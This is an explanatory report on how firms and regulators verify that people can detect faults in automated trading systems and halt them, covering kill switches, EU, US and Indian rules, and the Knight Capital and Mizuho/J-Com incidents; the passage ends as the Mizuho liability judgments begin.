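# Verifying Human Oversight of Automated Trading: Coverage, Response Times, Drills and the Authority to Halt

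## What does it take for a person to stop an automated trading system?

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Professionals now seldom trade any other way, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading is still algorithmic when a person approves each order before it goes out, because the computer has already set the price or size. An autonomous trading system decides on orders and sends them without that approval. It may follow fixed rules or use AI.

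Firms that run automated trading systems say that people supervise them and can stop them. Nobody can read thousands of orders a second, so in practice this means that someone will notice when the system goes wrong and halt it. A halt is any human or automatic action that stops an algorithm, a desk or a whole firm from sending orders. Supervisory readiness is the degree to which people can detect a fault, decide what to do and stop the system at any moment it trades. They may have very little time. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that Knight Capital, a US market maker, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after a software malfunction.

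Smaller faults were common at the time. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 market participants and found that two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (firms that trade their own money), two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had encountered at least one runaway algorithm. The sample was small, and the two-thirds figure slightly overstates how many firms had faults of their own. Clark and Ranjan (2012), in *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, report it as six of nine firms, one of which had only been caught in another firm's runaway algorithm.

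### The path of an order

A hypothetical firm runs 10 strategies on 2 trading venues (exchanges or other platforms that match buy and sell orders) for 14 hours a day, 250 days a year. A fault can begin in any of those 3,500 trading hours. One of the strategies identifies a stock as underpriced and signals a purchase of 500 shares.

The order management system turns that signal into an order and picks a venue. The order then passes through the firm's last checkpoint, its gateway, where a risk platform compares it with the firm's limits and can block it. The broker comes next and is financially responsible for its client's trades. If the firm has direct electronic access, meaning it sends orders to a trading venue through the broker's connection, the Chicago Fed's *Trading Infrastructure graphic* lists several ways for the broker to protect itself. The broker can route the client's orders through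 its own server, set limits on the venue's server, inspect the client's server for limits, or simply rely on the venue's checks.

The order goes through those checks at the venue before it reaches the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. If nobody is selling at the right price, the order waits in the order book, where the firm can still cancel it, as can the broker or the venue if they have the right tools. Once someone sells at that price, the order becomes a trade.

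So there are three places to block an order and three parties who may be able to cancel it. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), written by supervisors from ten countries and the EU, recommends such layering, which it calls "defense in depth". But the layers are only as good as the limits people set in them. The Chicago Fed researchers found that most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time, and that some clearing brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks. Those checks did not stop every erroneous order.

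### Automatic blocks, monitoring and the kill switch

A pre-trade control is an automatic check on an order before it reaches the market. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, lists the standard ones. Price collars reject orders priced too far from a reference price. Other limits cap the value and volume of an order and the number of messages a firm may send. Execution throttles count how many times a strategy has been applied and disable the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

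These controls can be soft blocks, which act as warnings that a trader can override, or hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader can get past it by changing its settings or by splitting the order into pieces small enough to pass.

Checks on single orders can also miss faults when a large order is sliced into small ones. A program stuck in a loop can send thousands of orders that are each ordinary. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total of the small orders against the large one they came from. A slow fault can still go undetected. One exchange told the Chicago Fed researchers that it could spot a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that added to its position little by little.

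Real-time monitoring is meant to catch this kind of fault. Software and staff watch the pattern of trading as it happens. Staff can stop an algorithm in one instrument or market, stop it everywhere, or use the kill functionality, often called a kill switch, to cancel the firm's unexecuted orders at once. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to a question from the industry, allows a mixture of procedures and switches, provided that a single decision is enough to cancel all of the firm's orders or any subset of them.

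ESMA calls a kill switch essential, but *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body FIA, describes it as a last resort that "may ultimately be considered redundant" where trader, broker and exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That is probably true of faults that somebody foresaw when setting the limits. The case for a human halt rests on unforeseen faults, because a firm cannot know in advance that its controls are adequate against them.

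The two bodies also define the term differently. The kill functionality in RTS 6 cancels waiting orders, and shutting down the algorithm is a separate item in the same rules. FIA's kill switch typically cancels waiting orders and also refuses new ones. The difference matters in an emergency because an algorithm that is still running can place new orders moments after someone cancels the old ones. By contrast, under Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* specification for its US futures exchange, the switch rejects new orders, but cancelling waiting ones is optional.

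### What a halt leaves behind

Even a perfect halt does not undo completed trades. Say a fault makes the invented firm's strategy repeat its buy order for 500 shares ten times a second. After two minutes it has sent 1,200 orders for 600,000 shares and bought 400,000 of them at $50. The halt cancels the orders for the remaining 200,000, but the firm still owns $20 million of stock it did not intend to buy, and a 2% fall in the price costs it $400,000. Exchanges sometimes annul erroneous trades, but FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) treats that as a remedy for exceptional cases.

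After a halt, someone has to decide what to do with the open position, and the halt may have made this harder. If the strategy had bought on one venue and was about to sell on another, stopping it leaves the firm holding what it bought. RTS 6 therefore calls for separate arrangements to manage outstanding orders and positions, and FIA notes that some kill switches block orders that add risk but let through orders that reduce it.

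Some waiting orders can survive as well. *Kill Switch*, a tool from the large US futures exchange operator CME Group, does not cancel mass quotes (prices sent in bulk), nor does it cancel any waiting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. A frightened person might cut the connection first, but that achieves less. According to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*, orders already in the market keep working after the exchange closes a firm's port, unless the firm has cancel-on-disconnect, a service that removes orders when a session drops. Even that service excludes orders that stand until a set date or until the customer withdraws them, according to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*.

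### Five links

A successful intervention takes five steps: the fault is detected, the alarm reaches someone, that person decides to stop the system, the halt is sent, and someone confirms that it worked.

Detection can start with a heartbeat, a simple signal that a program repeats at regular intervals. If the signal stops, an alert goes off. FIA recommends heartbeats for connections, along with broader tools that detect excessive messages or errant behaviour inside the firm's own systems. Detection fails when a fault looks like normal trading.

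The alarm must then reach a person who is awake, at hand and able to understand it. The firms that Clark and Ranjan interviewed sent traders sounds, text messages or emails when the system breached a limit, but only some of them also alerted risk staff. If the trader is the only recipient and is absent, no one is there to act on the alarm. Escalation, which means passing an alarm to someone with more knowledge or authority, solves this problem but delays the response.

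Deciding whether to halt a system is hard. A burst of orders may be a fault or the strategy working as intended in a volatile market, and a needless halt costs money and can leave the firm with half-finished trades. No preset threshold can determine when to halt, and FIA describes the use of a kill switch as a qualitative decision.

To halt an automated trading system, a person needs both permission and a working channel for sending the command. A major network failure at the firm can disable both the trading system and the back-up tools for cancelling orders. FIA warns that the exchange's cancel-on-disconnect service is then the only mechanical way left to cancel them.

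Confirmation is the easiest step to forget, because pressing the button feels like the end. CME Group blocks new orders in less than a second, but cancelling existing ones can take longer. The exchange returns a message for each order it cancels, and its *Kill Switch* specification for programmers tells users to contact the support desk to confirm the status of their orders. A firm can also compare its own records with a drop copy, the exchange's near-real-time report of what the firm's orders have done. Without some independent record, staff cannot tell whether the halt they requested has worked.

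Software sometimes handles most of the steps in stopping a trading system, and people step in when no automatic rule covers the fault. One firm told Clark and Ranjan about an algorithm that failed to log confirmations of its sell orders, so the trading platform kept sending more. The firm's risk platform detected the problem within seconds and shut down trading.

Chemical plants have dealt with this problem for longer, since they often rely on an operator to answer an alarm before a tank overflows. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines the safety function as the whole sequence of sensor, alarm, human response and output equipment. An article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) divides the human part into detecting, diagnosing and responding, and cites a study of 11 overflow incidents that found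 failures at each step. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot asks whether plants do enough to ensure the 90% chance of success they assume for such a response, which also depends on the instrument and the alarm working.

If each of five links works nine times in ten, and they fail independently, the chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the chain to work 90% of the time, each link needs to work about 98% of the time. In practice, failures are not fully independent, since one outage can silence the alarm and cut off access to the kill switch. Either way, the chain cannot be more reliable than its weakest link, so a better alarm does not help at an hour when nobody is there to hear it.

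### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show whether a person would be able to stop the system. These categories organise the question but are not an official standard, and the law has its own list of duties.

| Evidence | What it measures | Links it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified coverage | Share of trading time in which a competent person with halt authority is on duty and able to attend | The alarm reaches someone; that person can decide |
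| Response time | Time from the start of a fault until the halt has taken effect in the market | All five, as a single total |
| Drills | Whether staff detect and stop a simulated fault, with times and outcomes recorded | Up to all five, depending on where the drill starts and ends |
| Halt authority | Whether named people have permission to halt trading and the working technical access to do it | The decision and the sending; confirmation too, if the test cancels real orders |

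None of them can replace the others. Coverage can be complete even when the alarms are useless. Response times can be measured only for faults that somebody noticed. A drill that starts with a phone call announcing the fault doesn't test detection, and one that ends when a trader says "I would press the button now" doesn't test the last two links.

Each kind can also be weak, showing that a control exists, or stronger, showing that it works. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, makes this distinction formally. To test a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would do its job if performed by people with "the necessary authority and competence". To test its operation, the auditor checks whether it runs as designed and whether the people who perform it have that authority and competence. The standard ranks the methods of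 testing by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance of the control. Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective.

For a kill switch, inquiry means asking the head of trading whether the firm has one. Observation means watching someone open the screen, and inspection means reading the policy and the list of authorised users. Re-performance means pressing the button with orders in the market and counting the orders that remain. This last test disrupts business far more in trading than in accounting, which partly explains why a firm might prefer the other three.

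By that ranking, some of the best-known findings about kill switches are weak. All nine firms that Clark and Ranjan interviewed said they had a "kill button", but the interviews do not show whether the buttons worked. The buttons also differed in what they stopped (a trader, a strategy, a product, a venue or the whole firm), who could press them and which orders they deleted.

PCAOB adds that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. If every strategy trades on both venues, the invented firm has 20 combinations of strategy and venue. One failed halt is enough to expose a problem, but a successful halt of one strategy on one venue on a quiet morning tests only one combination, at one moment out of 3,500 hours.

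## What do the rules require firms to have and to show?

RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires a firm to have people watching its systems, a means of cancelling its orders and an emergency plan. It is less strict about proof, which comes mainly from a yearly report the firm writes about itself. US rules rely more on a signature from the broker's chief executive, and Indian rules rely more on exchanges and outside auditors.

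The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. As of October 2025, the UK text of the article on annual self-assessment differed from the EU original only in wording and in references to UK law.

### Who has to be watching

Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation comes closest to a rule on coverage. It requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time during the hours it sends orders to trading venues. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must either the risk management function or a separate risk control function. The separate function can be an outside company, as long as it does not report to the trader and can challenge them.

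The people monitoring trading must respond to problems "in a timely manner" and start remedial action where necessary. That could mean pressing the kill switch or phoning someone else who has access to it. RTS 6 does not explicitly require monitors to have the authority to halt trading, so a firm could have two people monitoring at every hour and still depend on a third person who may be unavailable.

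Article 3 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have enough skilled staff to manage its algorithms. The firm must specify the skills they need, keep those skills up to date through training and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff must be able to follow up automatic alerts and must have "sufficient authority to challenge" the people who run the algorithms. This is weaker than the authority to halt an algorithm. A risk officer who can tell a trader that an algorithm looks broken, but must wait for the trader to agree, seems to satisfy Article 3.

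Article 2 requires compliance staff to have, "at all times", either access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it. The handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has a similar rule for the compliance staff of trading venues. Article 16 adds that regulators, trading venues and any brokers or clearing firms a firm uses must always be able to reach its monitoring staff. A phone that someone always answers would meet much of what these rules require.

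The firm also has to test its emergency contact channels periodically, including the out-of-hours ones, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time. These tests do check escalation, but nothing else. A successful call at 3 a.m. shows that the head of trading answers the phone, but not that they can log in from home.

Article 18, on IT security, also requires a firm to be able to identify everyone with critical access rights to its systems, restrict their number and monitor their access. Access to the kill switch presumably counts as critical, so the firm should be able to produce a list of who can use it, which is useful evidence. Keeping the list short protects against intruders and mistakes but makes a 14-hour trading day harder to cover.

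### Does anyone have to test the kill switch?

Article 12 requires a firm to have kill functionality and to be able to trace each order to the algorithm that produced it and to the trader, desk or client responsible. Without that tracing, staff who wanted to stop one faulty algorithm might have to cancel every order. Article 12 does not require firms to test either capability, but two annual exercises elsewhere in RTS 6 are close to such a test.

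Article 14 requires firms to have business continuity arrangements for events such as the loss of staff, systems or a data centre. These must include a policy on using the kill functionality, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm where appropriate, and staff training. Firms must review and test the arrangements every year, which on a plain reading includes the shutdown. However, the article does not specify which scenarios to rehearse, who should take part or what to record, so a firm could rehearse only the move to its back-up site without practising order cancellation.

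Article 10 requires an annual stress test of the trading systems and of the controls in Articles 12 to 18, which include the kill functionality and real-time monitoring. The firm runs twice the highest volume of messages and trades that it handled in the previous six months. This is useful because a runaway algorithm can produce the kind of flood that might delay a cancel command. But the test must not affect the production environment, meaning the systems that trade. It can show that the software copes with the load, but not that a particular person's login works on a live venue.

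Article 14 also requires the firm to be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions". If the firm supplies most of the buying and selling prices in a thinly traded stock, withdrawing them all at once could move the market. Staff therefore need to know in advance when to cancel everything at once and when to withdraw gradually, because working that out during an emergency will slow them down.

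### The five-second limit

RTS 6 has one precise time limit that bears on human oversight, and it applies to software. Article 16 requires the monitoring system to generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm then needs a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible", but the five-second limit does not apply to that action.

The invented firm's looping strategy sends ten orders a second for 500 shares each. If an alert comes after five seconds, the strategy has already sent 50 orders for a total of 25,000 shares. If someone halts it at the two-minute mark, it has sent another 1,150 orders. RTS 6 contains no number for judging whether that person was too slow.

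The five-second period may also start late, because Article 16 does not define the "relevant event". If it means the moment trading breaches a limit, a fault that builds up a position gradually could run for an hour before the breach, and an alert four seconds after the breach would still be on time. A firm can therefore meet the five-second rule every time and still be very slow to respond to faults.

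### A report the firm writes about itself

Article 9 requires firms to produce a validation report each year covering their algorithms, governance, continuity arrangements and overall compliance. The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff. Internal audit checks it, if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. Article 9 itself does not require the firm to publish the report or send it to a regulator.

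ESMA wants firms to give a verdict in this report on each relevant article of RTS 6, with a clear rationale for the overall conclusion. That is better than a general assurance and makes reports easier to compare, but the report need not cover anything RTS 6 leaves out. No article sets a response time for people, so a firm can report compliance with every relevant article without ever having measured how quickly people respond.

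### ESMA's reading of the rules

ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 was partly a response to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The crash led ESMA and national regulators to examine firms' pre-trade controls together in 2024. They found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were not always robust.

ESMA interprets Article 16 as requiring two lines of defence: the trader, and a risk function that does not report to the trader, takes no direct part in the trader's activity and has the powers, tools and procedures to challenge them. The head of a trading desk cannot serve as the risk function because they are not independent of the desk's traders. An IT team cannot either, because ESMA does not regard it as having the powers and tools to challenge a trader. IT staff may well be the first to notice a fault, and may be able to cut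 the connection, but if a trader tells them the strategy is working as intended, they have little standing to disagree.

As ESMA reads the rules, the invented firm could not save money in the last few hours of its trading day by leaving one trader on duty and counting either the desk head at home or the IT night shift as the second line of defence.

The briefing also covers when firms must test their pre-trade controls. At a minimum, ESMA expects tests:

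- when the firm designs and calibrates a control, before putting it into use
- after any major change to the algorithm that governs the control, if the control sits inside one
- after an incident suggesting that the control may not work as designed, or after a major change in market conditions that could make it ineffective.

It also considers it good practice to test after every recalibration and to monitor how well the new settings work. Firms should also count how often each control is triggered. A limit that has not triggered in two years might be well set or far too loose, and the count gives staff a reason to find out which.

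ESMA goes a little further than RTS 6 on the kill switch. It says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including changes to kill switch logic and alert triggers. It also expects written procedures for when controls trigger repeatedly. Both help, but a firm could retest the software thoroughly without involving the person who would have to use it.

The briefing is non-binding, and firms can depart from it without explaining why, but ESMA encourages national regulators to use it when they authorise and inspect firms. If a firm counts its desk head as independent, its regulator may well conclude that the firm is breaking Article 16. UK regulators share the text of RTS 6 but are outside ESMA's remit.

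### The AI Act's human oversight article

The EU AI Act's article on human oversight applies only to high-risk AI systems. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside that category. A trading system could still be high-risk if the firm also used it for one of the Act's listed purposes, such as judging people's creditworthiness.

The exclusion may not last, since the high-risk list is reviewed every year. Meanwhile, an AI trading system can fall under the Act's transparency duties if its makers intend it to interact directly with people. Those duties help people know that they are dealing with a machine, but don't help anyone stop it.

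For now, RTS 6 is the main set of rules for AI trading too, although it does not specifically mention AI. ESMA recommends that regulators check how firms deal with AI in their annual self-assessments. It also points to the requirement that compliance staff understand in general terms how the algorithms operate, and concludes that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. ESMA is also concerned that many small recalibrations can add up to a materially different system that nobody has tested. This is a problem for oversight as well, because staff may be comparing the system's behaviour with how it behaved months ago.

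### The United States: a signature from the chief executive

The main US rule is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It applies to any broker or dealer that trades on an exchange or alternative trading system, or that gives someone else access to one. A trading firm that is not a broker or dealer is therefore subject to the controls of the broker whose connection it uses. The rule covers only securities, so it does not apply to futures trading.

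*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Only people the broker has approved may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a client cannot loosen its own limits.

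The rule does not mention a kill switch or a person stopping an algorithm. A control that rejects every further order once a client reaches its credit threshold amounts to an automatic halt on new orders, but it does not affect orders already waiting in the market.

As for evidence, the broker has to review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year, following written procedures, and document the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place. This is an attestation, a formal statement by a senior person that the firm meets a requirement, and it gives the chief executive a strong personal reason to ask difficult questions beforehand. But they certify that the controls are "reasonably designed" to manage risk, and they could honestly do so even if nobody at the firm had ever tried to stop an algorithm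 by hand.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, says on its *Market Access Rule* page that periodic testing of the controls is the basis for the certification. Its Rule 3110 is a general rule on supervision, and FINRA treats algorithmic trading as part of what a firm must supervise.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) lists more specific practices for firms to consider. One is a way to disable an algorithm or its platform quickly, "with a minimal number of steps". Others are alerts that quickly reveal unintended results, limits on traders' ability to evade controls, a log of significant system problems, and periodic training for supervisors and compliance staff. FINRA also suggests regular reviews of staffing levels, but for surveillance and answering regulators' inquiries, not for ensuring that someone is on duty to halt trading.

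FINRA based these suggestions largely on problems its staff had found in investigations and examinations. A firm that ignores them does not automatically break a rule, and FINRA warns that adopting them may not satisfy a firm's obligations.

The US has a formal qualification for some of the people involved. In a notice from the SEC (2016), FINRA proposed that anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy should register as a Securities Trader, along with anyone who supervises or directs that work day to day. FINRA announced in June 2016 that the SEC had approved the rule. Its wording covers building and changing algorithms, so someone who only watches a finished one overnight might not need to register under this rule.

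### India: exchanges hold a switch and auditors visit

India gives exchanges a much larger role. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, covers algorithms that ordinary investors use through their brokers. A broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and approval for any change. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange. The exchange monitors these orders at all times and must be able to use a kill switch on the orders from any one algorithm. After several delays, SEBI (2025) set 1 April 2026 as the date the rules would start to apply to all brokers.

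SEBI describes its kill switch as the last level of defence and expects it to halt trading automatically when pre-set conditions arise. In that respect it is more like the execution throttles in RTS 6 than the European kill switch, which a person decides to use. It also works when the broker's staff are absent or the broker's network is down, but only against faults that someone foresaw.

The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) also requires brokers that use algorithms to undergo an outside audit every six months. NSE's *System Audit of Trading Members* (2026) requires auditors to check whether the broker has real-time monitoring systems to identify and stop algorithms that misbehave, and pre-set parameters for stopping runaway algorithms automatically. Auditors must also verify that an algorithm stops by itself when its data feed fails.

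NSE has several rules to ensure that the audits are genuine. Auditors must come from its approved list, and may audit the same broker for at most three years in a row before taking a two-year break. They log their visits in a mobile app that records their location, and they keep screenshots, logs and other evidence for at least three years. If an audit finds serious problems with an algorithm and the broker trades with it before an auditor has confirmed the fix, the broker faces disciplinary action. Neither RTS 6 nor the Market Access Rule requires nearly as much outside checking.

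Indian rules also come closest to requiring rehearsals. Every registered strategy must run in a mock trading session or simulation at least once a month, even if it has not changed. A SEBI circular reproduced by TaxGuru instructs exchanges to suspend a broker's right to trade on its own account for at least one trading day if it misses mock sessions without a satisfactory reason. But these sessions test strategies and software, so a broker could pass every month without its staff having to notice or stop a fault.

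### No deadline for people, and no compulsory drill

RTS 6, the Market Access Rule, FINRA's notice, SEBI's circulars and NSE's checks on algorithmic trading set no deadline for a person to respond to an alarm and do not require a kill-switch drill for staff.

There are good reasons not to set one deadline for all firms. Thirty seconds might be far too long for a firm that sends thousands of orders a second, and needlessly short for one that spreads a single large order over a day. A deadline could also push staff to halt trading before they have thought it through, causing the disorder that Article 14 is supposed to prevent.

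But these reasons don't count against requiring each firm to set its own target and record how often it meets it. RTS 6 already takes this approach to system capacity by basing the stress test on twice each firm's own peak volume. A similar rule for staff could require each firm to work out how much damage its fastest algorithm might do per minute, choose a response time accordingly and rehearse meeting it.

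In the table, "required" means the text states the duty, "implied" means a firm could hardly comply with the text without fulfilling the duty, and "absent" means a firm could comply without fulfilling it.

| Evidence | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | US: Market Access Rule and FINRA | India: SEBI and NSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified coverage | Required: skilled staff in two separate roles monitor trading whenever the firm sends orders. Implied: someone with halt authority is within reach. | Implied by the duty to supervise trading. | Implied by the requirement for real-time monitoring. |
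| Response time | Absent for people. Alerts must come within five seconds. | Absent. FINRA suggests a quick way to disable an algorithm. | Absent. |
| Drills | Implied at most: firms test their continuity arrangements yearly, but no set scenario or timing applies. | Absent. | Absent for staff. Strategies must run in monthly mock sessions or simulations. |
| Halt authority | Required: kill functionality, and the ability to identify everyone with critical access. Absent: a live test of each person's access. | Implied by the broker's control over its limits. | Required: a kill switch at the exchange, and systems at the broker that can stop an algorithm. Absent: a test by named people. |

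## What happens when it is unclear who can stop trading?

Knight Capital, the market maker whose software ran out of control on 1 August 2012, was the first firm the SEC charged under the Market Access Rule. It agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes that morning in detail, but Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

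A Japanese case is better documented. In December 2005 the broker Mizuho Securities mistyped a sell order and could not cancel it, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange took too long to suspend trading. The lawsuit that followed lasted almost nine years and established what staff on both sides were doing, often to the second. Although a person made the original mistake, the exchange's computers went on filling the order automatically, so the staff faced the same problem of stopping a machine in time.

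### Old code on one server

Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to trading venues until it had filled the customer's order. It accounted for roughly 1% of all trading in listed US shares.

The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it back on.

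In late July 2012 Knight installed new router code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first warnings were internal emails, which orders for early trading began to generate at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them in the nearly 90 minutes before the fault began to cost the firm money.

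After the open, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. The server filled the orders and kept trading. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, somewhat above the $440 million the Chicago Fed reported in 2012.

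Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

### Knight's staff could see the problem

Senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building up in the 33 Account. They were using PMON, a tool that showed positions after trades had taken place. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure and did not display account limits, so users had to know the limits from memory. It also ran late when trading was heavy, which made its reports that morning inaccurate.

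The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

One of Knight's trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. The router had no similar control, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

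Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a reasonable guess, since undoing the most recent change is a common first step in a repair. But the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and new orders began to activate it there as well.

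The team seem to have focused on diagnosing the problem. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong diagnosis would have wasted time but not lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The SEC concluded that Knight needed to give its technology staff "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A kill switch that only cancelled waiting orders would probably not have saved Knight, because the router was turning new orders into trades almost continuously. Someone had to shut down the router or disconnect it.

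Before the Market Access Rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance, business and technology staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and decided that the firm met the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Even an accurate review of existing controls can miss a control that nobody has built.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification, which was defective.

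### Ten minutes in Tokyo

The Tokyo case concerned J-Com, a staffing company whose shares began trading on 8 December 2005. SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a set of seminar slides on the appeal judgment, reproduces the court's timeline. Sumida's *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade* translates much of the judgment into German.

A client of Mizuho wanted to sell one J-Com share for 610,000 yen. At 9:27:56 a Mizuho employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for 1 yen each. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares. The screen showed the warning "Beyond price limit", and the employee pressed Enter twice to dismiss it.

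In RTS 6 terms, the warning was a soft block. Mizuho had no hard block on orders for more shares than a company had issued, and it did not require a second person to check an order after a warning. The employee had received the terminal's manual but had not read it.

People at both organisations noticed the mistake within about a minute. Three exchange staff were watching J-Com because it was a new listing, and they had not expected any trades for some time. When trading began, they looked for large orders and found Mizuho's. One of the employee's colleagues also noticed the mistake at about 9:28 and entered a cancellation at 9:29:21, by which time 1,822 shares had been sold.

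The cancellation failed because a bug in the exchange's system had erased the record marking the order as partly filled, so the program treated the order as complete and stopped searching for it. The system returned a message that the whole order had been filled with 1,822 shares sold, which was impossible because the order was for 610,000 shares. Mizuho tried five more times to cancel the order and three times to change it.

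A software fix in 2000 introduced the bug, which appeared only under an unusual combination of conditions, including that the share had just begun trading. According to Sumida, the system had run for more than five years without the problem arising. A test of the cancel function on a share that had been trading for longer would presumably have succeeded.

Meanwhile, the exchange was calling Mizuho. On the first call, at 9:29:46, the supervisor reached someone other than Mizuho's registered contact and gave the wrong stock code. On the second, 53 seconds later, the supervisor gave the right code to a different employee, who promised to pass it on. On the third, at 9:32:39, the supervisor asked whether Mizuho knew the order was still there. The person who answered thought colleagues were dealing with it.

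None of the people who answered these three calls could remove the order. The calls may even have reassured the exchange that Mizuho had the problem under control.

### Who could suspend trading at the exchange?

The exchange could have suspended trading in J-Com at any point, but its internal rules required an executive officer to approve the suspension. The supervision group, which was watching the market, had to report the problem to an administration group. That group decided whether to propose a suspension and then instructed the supervision group to carry it out. The administration group followed the trading on a screen that could not send commands.

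So the people with the controls could not make the decision, and the people who had to propose it did not have the controls.

Four members of the administration group gathered around their screen at about 9:30. They alerted the head of the group, who was in a meeting and assumed that Mizuho would soon cancel a mistaken order. At 9:31:29 the number of shares sold passed the total that J-Com had issued. One of the four suggested that a suspension might be unavoidable, but the others questioned whether it was right to stop other investors from trading.

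The head left the meeting at about 9:32 or 9:33, spent about a minute catching up and began to favour a suspension. At about 9:34 the head walked over to the supervision group's office to see whether they were preparing for one. The head saw people gathered around the terminal and walked back without saying anything.

At about 9:36, Mizuho's head of equities told the exchange that the order was a mistake Mizuho could not cancel, and asked what to do. In Sumida's translation, the exchange replied that a broker must in principle cancel its own mistaken order, but that the exchange was also looking for a solution. A Mizuho employee who was listening decided not to count on a trading suspension.

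This employee had also already thought of having Mizuho buy the shares itself. But a limit on Mizuho's own terminal allowed only an order for 500 shares to go through. The same terminal had accepted the sale of 610,000 shares, perhaps because at 1 yen each their total value was so low. The employee switched to a terminal supplied by the exchange, which didn't have the limit, and bought the rest.

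The order disappeared at 9:37:17. Eight seconds later, the head of the administration group took over the phone to announce a suspension.

Mizuho had bought back 467,688 shares from itself, but other investors had bought about 142,000, nearly ten times as many as existed. Mizuho had to settle some of these purchases in cash, at 912,000 yen a share, according to Euromoney's *TSE sued over Mizuho keystroke blunder*. The total loss was about 40.7 billion yen.

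The approval process accounted for little of the delay. The court found that once the head of the group had decided to propose a suspension, phoning the officer and suspending trading would have taken about a minute. The exchange spent most of the other eight minutes waiting for Mizuho and discussing whether a suspension was justified.

### The judgments on liability

Mizuho sued the exchange for about 41.5 billion yen. Its contract with the exchange ruled out compensation unless the exchange had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so the outcome depended on which of the exchange's failures were that serious.

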